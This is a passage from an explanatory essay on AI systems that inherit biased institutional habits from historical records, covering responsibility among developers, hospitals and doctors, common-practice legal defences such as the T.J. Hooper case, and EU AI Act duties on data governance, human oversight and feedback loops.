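Withholding advice is ethical only while there is real doubt about whether it helps. Once good evidence shows that an alert prevents serious harm, a hospital can't deny it to some patients just to collect training data unaffected by the alert. Hard limits and emergency warnings should always stay on. Where advice can't be withheld, the organisation can test unaided decisions on simulated patients or in control-room drills. When there is time, an operator can also record a decision, then see the advice before anyone acts on that decision.

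### Who answers for an inherited habit

Laundering can leave nobody responsible for a bad practice. The developer can say that the model learned from the hospital's own records, the hospital can say that it bought a tested product, and the doctor can say that the advice matched what colleagues do, and all three claims may be true.

One argument for accepting "it matches current practice" as a defence is that banning the system protects nobody if staff would have made the same decision anyway. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing a model with the process the organisation would otherwise use, which may be staff discretion or a simple set of priority rules. English law also gives weight to common practice. Courts generally don't find a doctor negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, unless the practice can't withstand logical analysis.

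A model can also make a hidden habit measurable and correctable. An auditor can run a counterfactual audit on 10,000 invented patients, more than any doctor would agree to assess, and developers can correct a fault at every site with one update. But this only helps if someone checks the model. The St George's program did all the initial selection for about four years before anyone reported its bias.

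A system that always recommends the most common action doesn't really match current practice, because it replaces varied practice with a single action. It can also make that practice harder to challenge. Liu and colleagues warn that predictive models can lend legitimacy to cost-cutting policies that keep resources scarce. Following common practice isn't always a legal defence either. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios.

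An organisation may defend its system by saying that it only repeats what staff already did. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the system made things worse, provided that the organisation has measured the system's effect. It doesn't answer a complaint that the practice itself was unsafe. Models make habits easier to measure, so a developer who never tested for an unsafe one has less excuse than a doctor who saw only a few of the cases.

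A sensible division of responsibility would have the developer test the model for inherited habits and disclose the results. The organisation using the model would choose the outside standard, monitor the system and act on what it finds. Operators would be accountable for ignoring problems they knew about, but not for missing an error that the audit also missed. If the organisation decides to tolerate a habit, a named person should sign a statement of the reason and set a date to reconsider the decision.

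### General duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts part of this division into law for high-risk systems. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties.

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including some in policing and electricity supply |
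| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products covered by Annex I, including many medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

*Article 10 data and data governance* requires providers to keep training data representative, check it for harmful biases, and address where it came from and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, biases can be inherent in historical data (Future of Life Institute's copy of the text).

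Checking for such a bias may require sensitive information, like a person's ethnic origin. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, includes a new Article 4a that lets providers use this information when strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. Deployers may also use it, but the article doesn't require them to check for bias.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Those people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since the general warning that Vicente and Matute tested made little difference while the AI was on. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on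 providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Providers and deployers already have a separate duty to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The feedback-loop rule in the European Commission's *Article 15* covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. It is less clear whether the rule covers a system that stays fixed in use while its developer trains a replacement every year. Providers would still have to examine the training data for a high-risk replacement, with particular attention to data influenced by earlier outputs.

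A high-risk system already in use before the relevant date generally falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provision doesn't specify whether retraining on new records counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private company could keep using an older system with an inherited habit after that if nobody significantly changes its design.
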